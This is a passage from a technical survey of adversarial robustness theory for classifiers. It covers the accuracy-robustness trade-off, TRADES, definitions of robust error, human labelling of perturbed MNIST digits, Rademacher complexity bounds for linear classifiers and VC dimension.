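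With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the strong feature is right 95% of the time. The sign of a single weak feature is right only 51% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for clean accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features. An ℓ∞ adversary with ε = 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class, which makes the sign of the average wrong 99.9% of the time. The adversary can't change the sign of the strong feature, which is 1 away from zero.

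The theorem covers every classifier, linear or not. If p is at least 1/2 and below 1, and the ℓ∞ radius ε is at least 2η, then a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ implies

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

For the proof, let A be the classifier's error rate on inputs whose strong feature is right, and B its error rate on inputs whose strong feature is wrong. The clean error is pA + (1 − p)B, which is at most δ. Now let the adversary shift the weak features by 2η towards the wrong class and leave the strong feature alone. An input whose strong feature was right then looks exactly like an input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier misclassifies such inputs from the other class at rate B, and the same prediction is correct for the attacked input, so its accuracy on these attacked inputs is B. By the same argument, its accuracy on attacked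 inputs whose strong feature was wrong is A. The robust accuracy is therefore at most pB + (1 − p)A. Since p ≥ 1/2, this is largest when A = 0 and B = δ/(1 − p), which gives the bound.

With p = 0.95, the strong feature is wrong on 5% of inputs. A classifier with 1% clean error (δ = 0.01) can err on at most a fifth of those, so B is at most 0.2 and the robust accuracy is at most 0.95 · 0.2 = 19%. The limit is 76% at 96% clean accuracy and 95% at 95% clean accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong feature attains this last limit. Each point of clean accuracy above 95% lowers the limit by 19 points.

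Tsipras and colleagues also prove which classifier each training loss produces. When p ≤ 0.975 and η ≥ 4/√d, an SVM that minimizes the expected hinge loss, with a penalty set so that its weight vector has length 1, has over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy at ε ≥ 2η. An SVM that minimizes the worst-case hinge loss instead gives the weak features no weight and has accuracy p with or without an attack, for any ε below 1.

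Their experiments on CIFAR-10 show a similar cost. Ordinary training gave 92.2% clean accuracy, and adversarial training against ℓ∞ perturbations gave less at every radius:

| Radius in training and testing | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% |

On MNIST, adversarial training at ε = 0.3 lowered clean accuracy only slightly, from 99.3% to 97.4%. With only a few MNIST training images, it even raised clean accuracy, much as extra training data would. The CIFAR-10 figures are in the direction the theorem predicts, but they can't establish that CIFAR-10 has the structure the theorem assumes, because a training method that merely fails to find a good classifier would produce the same pattern.

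### The TRADES loss

If the two goals conflict, a training method should let its user choose the balance. Zhang and colleagues designed TRADES for this by replacing each part of the robust error with a surrogate loss. In the two-class case, let f(x) be the score, y = ±1 the label and φ a standard surrogate such as the hinge loss. The clean error is at most the average of φ(y f(x)). An input can add to the boundary error only if some x' in its ball has a score of the opposite sign, or zero, so that f(x)f(x') ≤ 0. At such a point φ(f(x)f(x')/λ) is at least 1, for any positive λ. Adding the two surrogates gives the training objective:

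$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\, \phi\big(y f(x)\big) + \max_{x' \in B(x,\varepsilon)} \phi\big(f(x)\, f(x')/\lambda\big) \Big]$$

Zhang and colleagues bound the difference between the robust error and the lowest clean error that any classifier can reach. For the hinge loss, this difference is at most the amount by which the average φ(y f(x)) exceeds its minimum, plus the second term of the objective. Other surrogates need a conversion between excess surrogate loss and excess error, which TRADES omits and uses λ to account for. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the two sides can be arbitrarily close for some distribution and classifier, so no better bound of this form holds for all distributions. The bound may still be loose for a particular dataset.

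The second term of the objective does not contain the label y, so it penalizes a network for changing its prediction within the ball whether or not the prediction at x is right. When λ is very large, this term is nearly constant, and in the strip example the minimizer approaches the Bayes classifier. When λ is close to zero, the minimizer approaches the classifier that predicts +1 everywhere. TRADES therefore lets the user choose a balance between clean and robust accuracy, but it does not remove the trade-off between them.

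TRADES reached a robust accuracy of about 57%, compared with at most about 47% for the earlier defences in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. It also won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which had about 2,000 submissions. Its decomposition of robust error may not explain the higher accuracy, since Rice and colleagues later matched it by stopping plain adversarial training early.

### Distances between classes

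Whether the trade-off is unavoidable for images depends on how close together images of different classes lie. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured this on four datasets. For each image they found the closest training image of another class, in ℓ∞ distance with pixel values from 0 to 1:

| Dataset | Usual ε | 2ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
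|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes. The SVHN figure leaves out three of the 73,257 training images, including a duplicate with conflicting labels and a very noisy image. Yang and colleagues also found a few duplicates and noisy images in Restricted ImageNet. Without these images, every distance between images of different classes exceeds 2ε, so the balls around them do not overlap.

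They then prove that separation is enough for a perfect classifier. The classifier predicts the class with the member nearest to the input. If any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, an input x of class y is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. Moving x by ε changes each distance by at most ε, so the moved input is at most ε from class y and at least 2r − ε from any other class. The prediction therefore stays correct whenever ε < r. For CIFAR-10, taking the measured separation of 0.212 as 2r gives r = 0.106, or about 27/255, over three times the usual radius of 8/255.

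This classifier measures distances to every input that the distribution can produce, whereas the table gives distances between the images in a sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the difference and say that their results don't imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the distribution. They argue that close pairs of images from different classes must be rare, since none appear between the test and training sets. They also object that the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues is not separated, because Gaussian features can take any value. Their other objection is that the theorem requires ε ≥ 2η, whereas the usual radii for images are well below the separation.

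But samples from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. Among 50,000 inputs drawn with d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the closest pair with different labels is almost certain to be more than 4 apart in ℓ∞ distance, because that distance is the largest difference in any coordinate and the inputs have independent noise in 10,000 coordinates. At ε = 0.06, the balls around two inputs would overlap only if the inputs were at most 0.12 apart, so the sample looks separated by a factor of more than 30. Yet no classifier has both 99% clean accuracy and more than 19% robust accuracy on this distribution. The measurements on images therefore remove one reason to expect a trade-off, that images of different classes nearly coincide, but they do not prove that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on new images.

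### What training finds instead

Training has not produced such a classifier for CIFAR-10, if one exists. Yang and colleagues trained networks by several methods and tested them with 10-step PGD at ε = 0.031. They also tried dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that switches off random units during training.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean test accuracy | Robust test accuracy | Robust generalization gap (points) |
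|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.5% | 49.9 |
| Adversarial training with dropout | 85.2% | 43.1% | 44.1 |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 48.6% | 42.7 |
| TRADES with dropout | 84.7% | 52.3% | 26.5 |

Robust accuracy on the training images is the test accuracy plus the gap. For adversarial training it is about 93%, so the network is close to the perfect classifier of the separation theorem, but only on the training images. With TRADES, dropout narrowed the gap by 16 points, but only about 4 of those came from better test accuracy and the rest from a worse fit to the training images. With adversarial training, dropout slightly lowered robust test accuracy. Dropout helped more on SVHN, where it raised the robust test accuracy of one TRADES network from 54.4% to 62.4% and its clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1%.

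Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off results from current training methods. The large gaps make this plausible, but they don't explain why the robust networks' clean accuracy is about ten points below the ordinary network's. Even when a robust classifier exists, learning it can take more data than achieving clean accuracy does, as in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that the same holds for a family of distributions on which a learner can find a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy.

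### Three definitions of robust error

All of these results treat the label of the ball's centre as correct for every point in the ball. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) compared this definition with two others in use. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) examined two of the three under different names.

| Definition | An input x counts as an error if, for some x' in its ball, | Name in Diochnos and colleagues | Name in Gourdeau and colleagues |
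|---|---|---|---|
| Centre's label | the prediction at x' differs from the true label of x | corrupted instance | constant in the ball |
| True label | the prediction at x' differs from the true label of x' | error region | exact in the ball |
| Prediction change | the prediction at x' differs from the prediction at x | prediction change | – |

If the true label is constant in every ball, the centre's-label and true-label definitions agree. If the classifier is also right at every centre, all the definitions agree.

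A one-dimensional example shows how clean accuracy and robust accuracy can differ. The true label is +1 for positive inputs and −1 otherwise. For the input 0.2 with ε = 0.3, the ball runs from −0.1 to 0.5, so the true label changes inside it. Each classifier in the table predicts +1 above a threshold.

| Classifier's threshold | Centre's label | True label | Prediction change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the true rule) | error | no error | error |
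| −0.2 | no error | error | no error |
| 0.6 | error | error | no error |

Under the centre's-label definition, the true rule counts as non-robust, while a wrong rule counts as robust. Gourdeau and colleagues give a more extreme example using parity functions, which output whether the number of ones among some chosen bits of the input is odd. Flipping any one of the chosen bits changes the true label. The true parity function therefore has a robust error of 100% at a radius of one bit under the centre's-label definition, but zero under the true-label definition.

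The definition also matters for the trade-off theorem. Take an attacked input in the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, with p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, whose original label was +1 and whose strong feature matches that label. The strong feature favours +1 by odds of 19 to 1. After the attack, the weak features average about −0.03 and favour −1 by odds of about e^18, or 66 million to 1, so the most probable label at the new point is −1. If that label counts as the truth, the Bayes classifier is right at the attacked point and the conflict between correctness and robustness disappears. Diochnos and colleagues cite the theorem as an example of this conflict under the definition that uses the centre's label.

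Each reading is right for some purposes. If someone has tampered with an image, the user wants the label of the original, which is the label of the centre x. If the question is whether the classifier can err on a legitimate input x' near x, the true label of x' matters.

Diochnos and colleagues show how large the difference can be for a simple learner. Inputs are strings of 100 random bits, and the true rule outputs "yes" when a particular set of bits are all 1. The learner starts by requiring all 100 bits to be 1 and drops a requirement only when a "yes" example contradicts it. If the true rule involves 20 bits, about one input in a million is a "yes" example, so a sample of 7,232 almost never contains one. The learner then keeps all 100 requirements and predicts "no" on almost every input, with a tiny clean error. Changing its prediction takes about 50 bit flips on average, so it looks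 very robust by the prediction-change and centre's-label definitions. But it takes only about 10 flips to reach an input where the learner is wrong, because those flips change the true label to "yes" while the prediction stays "no".

On this evidence, Diochnos and colleagues prefer the true-label definition, as do Gourdeau and colleagues. Under it, a classifier with a small clean error can still have a large robust error. For uniformly random strings of d bits, Diochnos and colleagues prove that an adversary can raise any classifier's error from 1% to 50% by flipping about 1.17√d bits, and to 99% by flipping about 2.34√d. For 10,000 bits, that is about 117 and 234 flips. The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, which gives a minimum size for the set of inputs within a given number of flips of the error region. They note that the result does not cover distributions that generate images.

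The true-label definition has the drawback of requiring labels for points outside the data. Gourdeau and colleagues illustrate this with a distribution where the first two bits of every input are equal. One rule copies the first bit and another copies the second. The two rules agree on every sample, but they disagree once either bit is flipped. If the true rule is picked at random from the two, any learner has an expected robust error of at least 50%, although its clean error may be zero. The centre's-label definition avoids this problem because it needs only the label of x. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that researchers have studied the true-label definition much less.

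### Small changes that alter the label

Most work that applies the centre's label to the whole ball assumes that ε is too small for the true label to change. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested this assumption on MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). For each digit, their algorithm found the most similar training image of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and moved the digit towards it within the permitted ball. One of the researchers also edited digits by hand under the same limits. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a label different from the original.

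| Permitted change | By algorithm | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

When the algorithm could instead change a small number of pixels by any amount, it succeeded on 55% of digits and altered about 25 of the 784 pixels. The labellers almost always agreed with one another on unaltered digits.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested several networks on digits that had been altered enough for people to label them differently. At ε = 0.3, an ordinary network's prediction matched the new human label 33% of the time. The prediction of a network adversarially trained at that radius never matched it, because the network kept predicting the original digit, as it was trained to do. The samples were small, but across a range of networks, those trained at larger radii matched the new label less often. Even training at radii below 0.1 had some effect.

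One of the networks has a certificate proving that, for at least 87% of test images, it predicts the original label throughout the ball of radius 0.4. On the 100 digits the algorithm altered at that radius, the network matched the original labels 96% of the time but the human labels only 63% of the time (60% according to the paper's introduction). On the hand-edited digits, it matched the human labels 12% of the time. The certificate is mathematically correct, but it only guarantees agreement with the original label. A generalization bound on the robust margin loss has the same limitation, because the loss counts predictions of the original label as correct even where people would assign a different one.

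Separation between classes doesn't prevent this. The closest MNIST training images of different classes are 0.737 apart, so at ε = 0.3 their balls do not overlap and the separation theorem gives a perfectly robust classifier for the training set. Yet about a quarter of the hand edits at that radius turned the digit into another one. The altered digits lie inside the balls but not in the dataset, whose images are all centred and straightened, so neither training nor testing penalizes a network for getting them wrong. When Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to adversarial training, the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained at large radii still did worse than an ordinary network.

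Under an ℓp norm, no single radius includes every change that preserves an image's class and excludes every change that alters it. In an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch, replacing the bird with a pineapple is a change of ℓ2 size 19, and random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A classifier should change its label for the pineapple but not for the noise, yet a ball of radius 19 around the photograph contains both images. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance under which images of the same class are always closer than images of different classes is as hard as classifying the images, because a nearest-neighbour rule using that distance would classify every image correctly.

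For CIFAR-10, their evidence of changed labels comes from perturbations larger than the usual 8/255. Other researchers reliably fooled human labellers with ℓ∞ changes of 25/255, and Tsipras and colleagues could turn images of one class into plausible images of another at 32/255. Some defences already aim for robustness at 32/255, but a network that achieved it would have to give the original and altered images the same label.

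## The first bounds: linear classifiers

In 2018, Khim and Loh (*Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*) and Yin and colleagues independently tried to bound the robust generalization gap with Rademacher complexity, a standard tool of learning theory. Both groups started with linear classifiers because a formula then gives the worst point in the ball.

### Fitting random signs

Take a set H of functions and a sample z₁, …, zₙ. Toss a fair coin for each example to get signs σᵢ = ±1, then look for the function in H whose values line up best with those signs. The Rademacher complexity of H is the average of this best alignment over all coin tosses:

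$$\mathfrak{R}(H) = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h\in H}\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\, h(z_i)\Big]$$

The complexity is 0 for a class with only one function, because the random signs average out, and 1 for a class that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 on the sample. A class that fits random signs well can also fit chance patterns in the training sample, so its training loss is a poor guide to its loss on new data.

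Yin and colleagues bound robust error using a standard theorem about losses between 0 and 1, in which 𝕽 is the complexity of the losses. The theorem puts no condition on how the loss depends on x, so it applies unchanged to the worst loss in the ball around x. The hard part is computing 𝕽 for worst-case losses.

Two steps simplify that computation. Khim and Loh move the worst case out of the loss and into the classifier. For two classes with labels y = ±1 and a single score f(x), the margin is y f(x), and they define a transformed classifier Ψf by

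$$y\,\Psi f(x,y) = \min_{x'\in B(x,\varepsilon)} y f(x')$$

The ordinary margin of Ψf is the robust margin of f. If the loss falls as the margin rises, the worst loss of f in the ball equals the ordinary loss of Ψf. The second step uses the contraction inequality. The ramp loss has slope at most 1/γ, so the complexity of the losses is at most 1/γ times the complexity of the robust margins. The remaining step is to bound the complexity of the robust margins.

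### The linear derivation

Let f(x) = w·x, with ‖w‖ₚ ≤ W and 1/p + 1/q = 1. An ℓ∞ adversary can lower the margin by ε times the dual norm ‖w‖₁, so the robust margin is

$$RM(x,y) = y\, w\cdot x - \varepsilon\|w\|_1$$

Without an adversary, the definition of the dual norm gives the complexity directly:

$$\mathfrak{R}_{\text{clean}} = \frac{W}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i x_i\Big\|_q$$

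The labels drop out because σᵢyᵢ is also a fair coin. With an adversary, the complexity of the robust margins is

$$\mathfrak{R}_{\text{adv}} = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma \sup_{\|w\|_p\le W}\Big[\, w\cdot\sum_i \sigma_i y_i x_i \;-\; \varepsilon\|w\|_1 \sum_i \sigma_i \Big]$$

The penalty ε‖w‖₁ is the same for every example, so it multiplies the sum of the signs. The supremum of the bracket is at most the sum of the suprema of its two terms, and the first term gives the clean complexity. If the signs sum to a positive number, the second term is largest at w = 0, where it is zero; if they sum to a negative number, it is largest at the w with the largest ℓ1 norm. The absolute value of the sum averages at most √n, and by symmetry half of that average comes from negative sums. The second term therefore adds at most ε/(2√n) times the largest ‖w‖₁ in the class.

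That largest value is W·d^(1/q). A vector reaches it by spreading its weight equally, with d entries of size W·d^(−1/p).

Yin and colleagues state the result with bounds on both sides:

$$\max\Big\{\mathfrak{R}_{\text{clean}},\; c\,\frac{\varepsilon W d^{1/q}}{\sqrt n}\Big\} \;\le\; \mathfrak{R}_{\text{adv}} \;\le\; \mathfrak{R}_{\text{clean}} + \frac{\varepsilon W d^{1/q}}{\sqrt n}$$

Here c is an unspecified constant between 0 and 1. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) halves the added term on the right, as in the derivation above, and shows that c can be 1/(2√2), about 0.35.

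Their proof of the lower bound uses symmetry. Reversing all the coin tosses doesn't change their distribution, and replacing w by −w doesn't change the class, so the complexity stays the same if the penalty enters with a plus sign. The average of the two versions is at least as large when w is chosen separately for each as when both use the same w. With a common w the penalties cancel, which leaves the clean complexity. If the two versions instead differ in the sign of the data term, the data cancel and the penalty remains, which gives the other half of the lower bound. Yin and colleagues treat one step of their proof as an equality, but it is only an upper bound when the penalty outweighs the data in some coordinate. Their theorem is still correct, since the symmetry argument doesn't need that step.

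For p = 1, q is infinite and d^(1/q) is 1. The constraint then limits the ℓ1 norm of the weights, which determines how far an ℓ∞ adversary can reduce the margin, so the margin can fall by at most εW whatever the dimension. For p = 2, the ℓ1 norm of a weight vector can be up to √d times its ℓ2 norm.

### When the added term matters

CIFAR-10 images have d = 3,072 values, and there are n = 50,000 training images. Take ε = 8/255 and W = 1. In the version of Yin and colleagues, the ball adds

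$$\frac{8}{255}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{3072}}{\sqrt{50000}} \approx 0.0078 \quad (p=2), \qquad \frac{8}{255}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{50000}} \approx 0.00014 \quad (p=1)$$

For p = 2, the clean complexity is at most WB/√n, where B is the largest ℓ2 norm of an input. With pixels between 0 and 1, B can be as large as √3072 ≈ 55.4, which gives a bound of 0.248. The ball raises this bound by about 3%. If every input has norm at most 1, the clean bound is 0.0045, and the ball adds 1.7 times that amount.

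The ratio of the two terms is ε√d/B, where the numerator is the Euclidean distance from the centre of the ℓ∞ ball to a corner, here about 1.74. Dimension dominates when that distance is comparable to the length of the inputs. For inputs of length 1, this adversary is extreme, because an image of that length with evenly spread brightness has pixel values of about 0.018, and an adversary with ε = 0.031 could erase it. Rescaling ordinary images to length 1 requires shrinking ε by the same factor, which returns the ratio to about 3%.

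The comparison between p = 1 and p = 2 also depends on W. A vector with equal weights on all pixels and Euclidean length 1 has an ℓ1 norm of 55.4. The ℓ1 class includes this vector only if W is at least 55.4, and at W = 55.4 the added term is again 0.0078. An ℓ1 constraint helps when a good classifier needs only a few pixels. However, the usual clean bound for p = 1 grows with dimension because it contains √(2 log(2d)). For pixels up to 1, that bound on CIFAR-10 is 0.019 at W = 1 and 1.04 at W = 55.4, compared with 0.248 for p = 2.

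The bound on robust error includes the complexity multiplied by 2/γ. With p = 2, pixels between 0 and 1, γ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the robust error is at most the robust margin loss on the training sample plus 0.53. The ball accounts for less than 0.02 of the 0.53.

A much larger effect of the ball is on the training loss. Every margin falls by ε‖w‖₁, which can be as much as 1.74 here, and collecting more data doesn't reduce it. Khim and Loh separate the two effects in a bound for the hinge loss:

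$$\text{robust loss} \le \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max\{0,\,1-y_i f(x_i)\} + \varepsilon\|w\|_*\,\widehat{R}_1(f) + \frac{2M_2B}{\sqrt n} + \frac{\varepsilon M_*}{\sqrt n} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here M₂ and M∗ are the largest Euclidean and dual norms of w in the class, and R̂₁ is the share of training examples with robust margin at most 1. The theorem requires losses of at most 1, so the left side is best read as the hinge loss capped at 1, which is the ramp loss with γ = 1. The second term is zero if every training example has a robust margin above 1, and the fourth shrinks as the sample grows.

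Khim and Loh conclude that adversarial perturbations have "somewhat limited effects" on generalization, whereas Yin and colleagues call the dimension dependence unavoidable. The added term is essentially the same in both analyses. Khim and Loh treat M∗ as a fixed limit on the class, so d never appears, while Yin and colleagues fix the ℓp norm of w, which means M∗ can grow with d.

### Other balls

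Awasthi and colleagues extend the result to a ball in any ℓr norm. The margin now falls by ε times the dual norm of w, and they compute how large that dual norm can be when ‖w‖ₚ ≤ W. The added complexity is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon W}{2\sqrt n}\,\max\{1,\; d^{\,1-1/r-1/p}\}$$

and their lower bound contains the same power of d. For d = 3,072 the last factor is:

| Ball around the input | ‖w‖₁ ≤ W | ‖w‖₂ ≤ W | ‖w‖∞ ≤ W |
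|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 1 | 55.4 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 55.4 | 3,072 |

The factor is 1 whenever 1/r + 1/p ≥ 1. Awasthi and colleagues therefore recommend penalizing w in a norm that meets this condition, such as the dual of the ball's norm. For an ℓ2 adversary, the ordinary Euclidean penalty suffices. For p = 2, an ℓ2 ball of radius 128/255, common in CIFAR-10 experiments, adds about 0.0011 to the complexity, while an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 adds about 0.0039. The ℓ∞ ball adds more because its corners are about 3.5 times as far from its center as the surface of the ℓ2 ball.

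They also improve the clean term for p between 1 and 2. The usual bound takes the ℓq norm of each input, then combines these norms across the sample. Theirs takes the Euclidean norm of each coordinate across the sample, then combines these norms across coordinates. Consider four inputs in four dimensions, each with a single 1 in a different coordinate, and let q = 4. The true average norm of the signed sum is 1.41, while the usual bound gives 3.46 and theirs gives 1.86. The two bounds agree for p = 2, so the CIFAR-10 figures above for p = 2 do not change.

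### More than two classes

With K classes, each class k has a weight vector wₖ, and Yin and colleagues assume that ‖wₖ‖ₚ ≤ W for all of them. For a fixed γ, with probability at least 1 − δ, every such classifier satisfies

$$R_0(f) \le \widehat R_\gamma(f) + \frac{4KW}{\gamma}\Big[\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt K\, d^{1/q}}{\sqrt n} + \frac1n\sum_{y=1}^K \mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big\|\sum_{i:\,y_i=y}\sigma_i x_i\Big\|_q\Big] + 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

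The printed constant is 2KW/γ, but the proof gives 4KW/γ. The proof bounds the complexity by 2KW/γ times the bracketed term, and the general theorem then multiplies the complexity by two.

The factor K arises because the proof bounds the complexity of the margin over each rival class k separately, with its penalty ε‖w_y − wₖ‖₁, and then adds the K results. The extra √K arises because the penalty, which was the same for every example in the two-class case, now depends on the true class y. The proof therefore handles the examples of each class separately. Each group of n_y examples contributes a term of order √n_y, and these terms add up to at most √(Kn).

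With K = 10 and the CIFAR-10 values used above for p = 2, the ball contributes 0.98/γ, and the data term can be as large as 31/γ for classes of equal size. The bound is below 1 only when γ exceeds about 33. The corresponding clean theorem has a term of 9.9/γ, because its proof doesn't split the data by class. Setting ε to zero in the robust bound therefore doesn't recover the clean one. About two-thirds of the robust bound's data term comes from the method of proof, so subtracting one bound from the other would greatly overstate the effect of the adversary. Yin and colleagues claim the dimension dependence only for their upper bound.

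### Tests on MNIST

They tested on MNIST whether an ℓ1 penalty narrows the robust generalization gap and whether the gap widens with dimension, as predicted. For each run they drew 1,000 training images at random, few enough to make overfitting visible. They then trained a ten-class linear classifier to minimize the cross-entropy at the worst point in an ℓ∞ ball around each image, plus λ times the sum of the absolute weights. They could compute the worst points directly from the linear formula instead of searching for them. They repeated each setting ten times with new samples.

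The penalty experiment compared λ = 0, 0.001 and 0.002 at radii up to 0.03. The gap between training and test accuracy under attack narrowed as λ rose. Yin and colleagues report the results only as curves, on an axis from 5 to 35 percentage points. They also trained a four-layer network with PGD on the whole MNIST training set, with λ up to 0.008 and radii of 0.05 and 0.2. The gap narrowed there too, on an axis that ends at 5 points. They plot only the gap, not the training and test accuracies themselves. A stronger penalty makes the training data harder to fit, so a narrower gap need not mean higher robust accuracy on new images.

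The dimension experiment used no penalty and three versions of each image, with 196, 784 and 3,136 pixels. In the smallest version, one pixel replaced each 2×2 patch of the original, and its value was the square root of the patch's sum of squares. In the largest, four pixels of value a/2 replaced each pixel of value a. Both changes preserve the image's Euclidean length, so B stays the same while √d goes from 14 to 28 to 56. At radii up to 0.015, the gap was wider in higher dimensions, as predicted.

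But the enlarged images contain no information that the originals lack. Replacing each weight of a linear classifier for the originals with four copies of half its size gives the same scores on the enlarged images. The Euclidean norm of the weights is also unchanged, but their ℓ1 norm doubles, so at the same ε the adversary lowers every margin by twice as much. No other classifier can avoid this, because averaging the weights within each patch leaves the scores unchanged and never raises the ℓ1 norm. Enlarging the images this way from 784 to 3,136 pixels is exactly equivalent to doubling ε on the originals. The experiment supports the formula, in which ε and √d appear as a product, but it isn't evidence that sharper photographs are harder to classify robustly, because pixels in a sharper photograph don't get darker as they do here, so B grows with √d as well.

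### From complexity to a trained classifier

An upper bound on complexity limits the gap between training and test loss for every classifier in the class, including the one training selects. A lower bound is much weaker evidence about training, because it implies at most that some classifier in the class has a large gap, and training may never select that one. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their lower bound is on complexity, not generalization, but argue that complexity matches the largest gap in a class closely enough to be informative.

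The lower bound is on the complexity of the robust margins, but the theorem on robust error requires the complexity of the losses. Doubling W doubles the lower bound, without limit, while losses between 0 and 1 can't have a complexity above 1/2. The penalty ε‖w‖₁ is also the same for every input, so it lowers the average margin on the training sample and on new data equally and doesn't change the difference between them. It still contributes to the Rademacher complexity, because the random signs multiplying it don't always sum to zero, and this contribution accounts for the entire dimension-dependent term.

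The penalty does matter once the loss has a threshold, since the robust error is the share of inputs with a clean margin of at most ε‖w‖₁, but a different proof almost removes the dimension from the bound. The proof fixes in advance a list of N thresholds, spaced 0.1 apart, that covers every possible value of ε‖w‖₁. It applies the ordinary clean bound at each threshold, with δ/N in place of δ, and then uses the first threshold at or above the actual penalty. The training term becomes the robust margin loss at γ + 0.1, and the complexity term is the clean one. For CIFAR-10 with p = 2 and W = 1, the penalty is at most 1.74, so 18 thresholds are enough, and they raise the last term of the bound from 0.018 to 0.024. The dimension now enters only through log N, so a bound on robust error does not need the power of d that is unavoidable in the complexity of robust margins.

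The Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues shows the opposite failure, where complexity hardly changes but learning gets harder. In the example with d = 10,000, σ = 5 and ε = 0.25, learning took about four training examples for robust accuracy and one for clean accuracy. The inputs have length about 510 and the corners of the ball are 25 from its centre, so for p = 2 the adversary raises the complexity bound by at most 5%. The ball makes little difference because the clean bound is already so loose.

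Upper bounds carry over to training if the algorithm keeps the weights small. *Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise* (Zou, Frei and Gu, 2021) proves this for gradient descent on the exact worst points of a linear classifier. For any reference vector w∗, some step of training reaches a robust training loss close to that of w∗, with weights no further from w∗ than the starting weights were. The weights therefore stay in a bounded region, where the complexity argument of Yin and colleagues applies. The trained classifier's robust loss on new data then exceeds that of w∗ by terms that shrink as n grows.

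For an ℓ2 ball, the part of their bound due to the adversary has no dimension factor. For an ℓ∞ ball, this part depends on the radius, the dual norm of w∗ and a prefactor that includes the dimension, because gradient descent controls the Euclidean distance to w∗ and not the ℓ1 norm. Under further conditions on the distribution, Zou and colleagues also bound the robust error itself, even with noisy labels. If the best linear classifier has robust error OPT, training reaches an error of order √OPT for ℓ2 balls, up to logarithmic factors. For ℓ∞ balls, the order is d^(1/4)√OPT + d^(1/2)·OPT. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that training against an ℓ∞ adversary does worse in high dimensions.

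Evidence of failure must come from studying the trained model directly. *On the Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training* does this for linear regression with squared loss. In low dimensions, the trained model's adversarial risk converges to the smallest achievable value, but in high dimensions the model can fit the training data exactly, which prevents it from converging to the best robust model. The paper studies a remedy inspired by the lasso, a regression method with an ℓ1 penalty on the weights.

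## Which classes can be learned robustly at all

The bounds for linear classifiers depend on the size of the weights. An older theory is based instead on how many different labellings a class of classifiers can produce. Its guarantees hold for every data distribution, so it can also be used to show that some classes can't be learned robustly, however much data is available.

### VC dimension

A class of binary classifiers shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points +1 or −1, some classifier in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension v, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set the class shatters. On a line, the classifiers that predict +1 above some threshold shatter any single point but no pair, because none of them labels the lower point +1 and the higher one −1. Their VC dimension is therefore 1. Linear classifiers in d dimensions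 have VC dimension d + 1.

A finite v also limits the number of labellings on larger sets. By Sauer's lemma, a class produces at most (en/v)^v labellings on n ≥ v points. With v = 10 and n = 1,000, this bound is about 10²⁴, out of roughly 10³⁰¹ possible labellings, so such a class is unlikely to fit a large sample by chance.

The classical theorem follows from this count. Let β be the error we will accept. If v is finite, picking any classifier with the lowest training error works for every distribution. When some classifier in the class makes no errors, a sample of order v/β is enough, up to a logarithmic factor. Otherwise, a sample of order v/β² brings the error within β of the best in the class. If v is infinite, no learner can give such a guarantee. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* points out that the lower bounds on the sample size are also linear in v.

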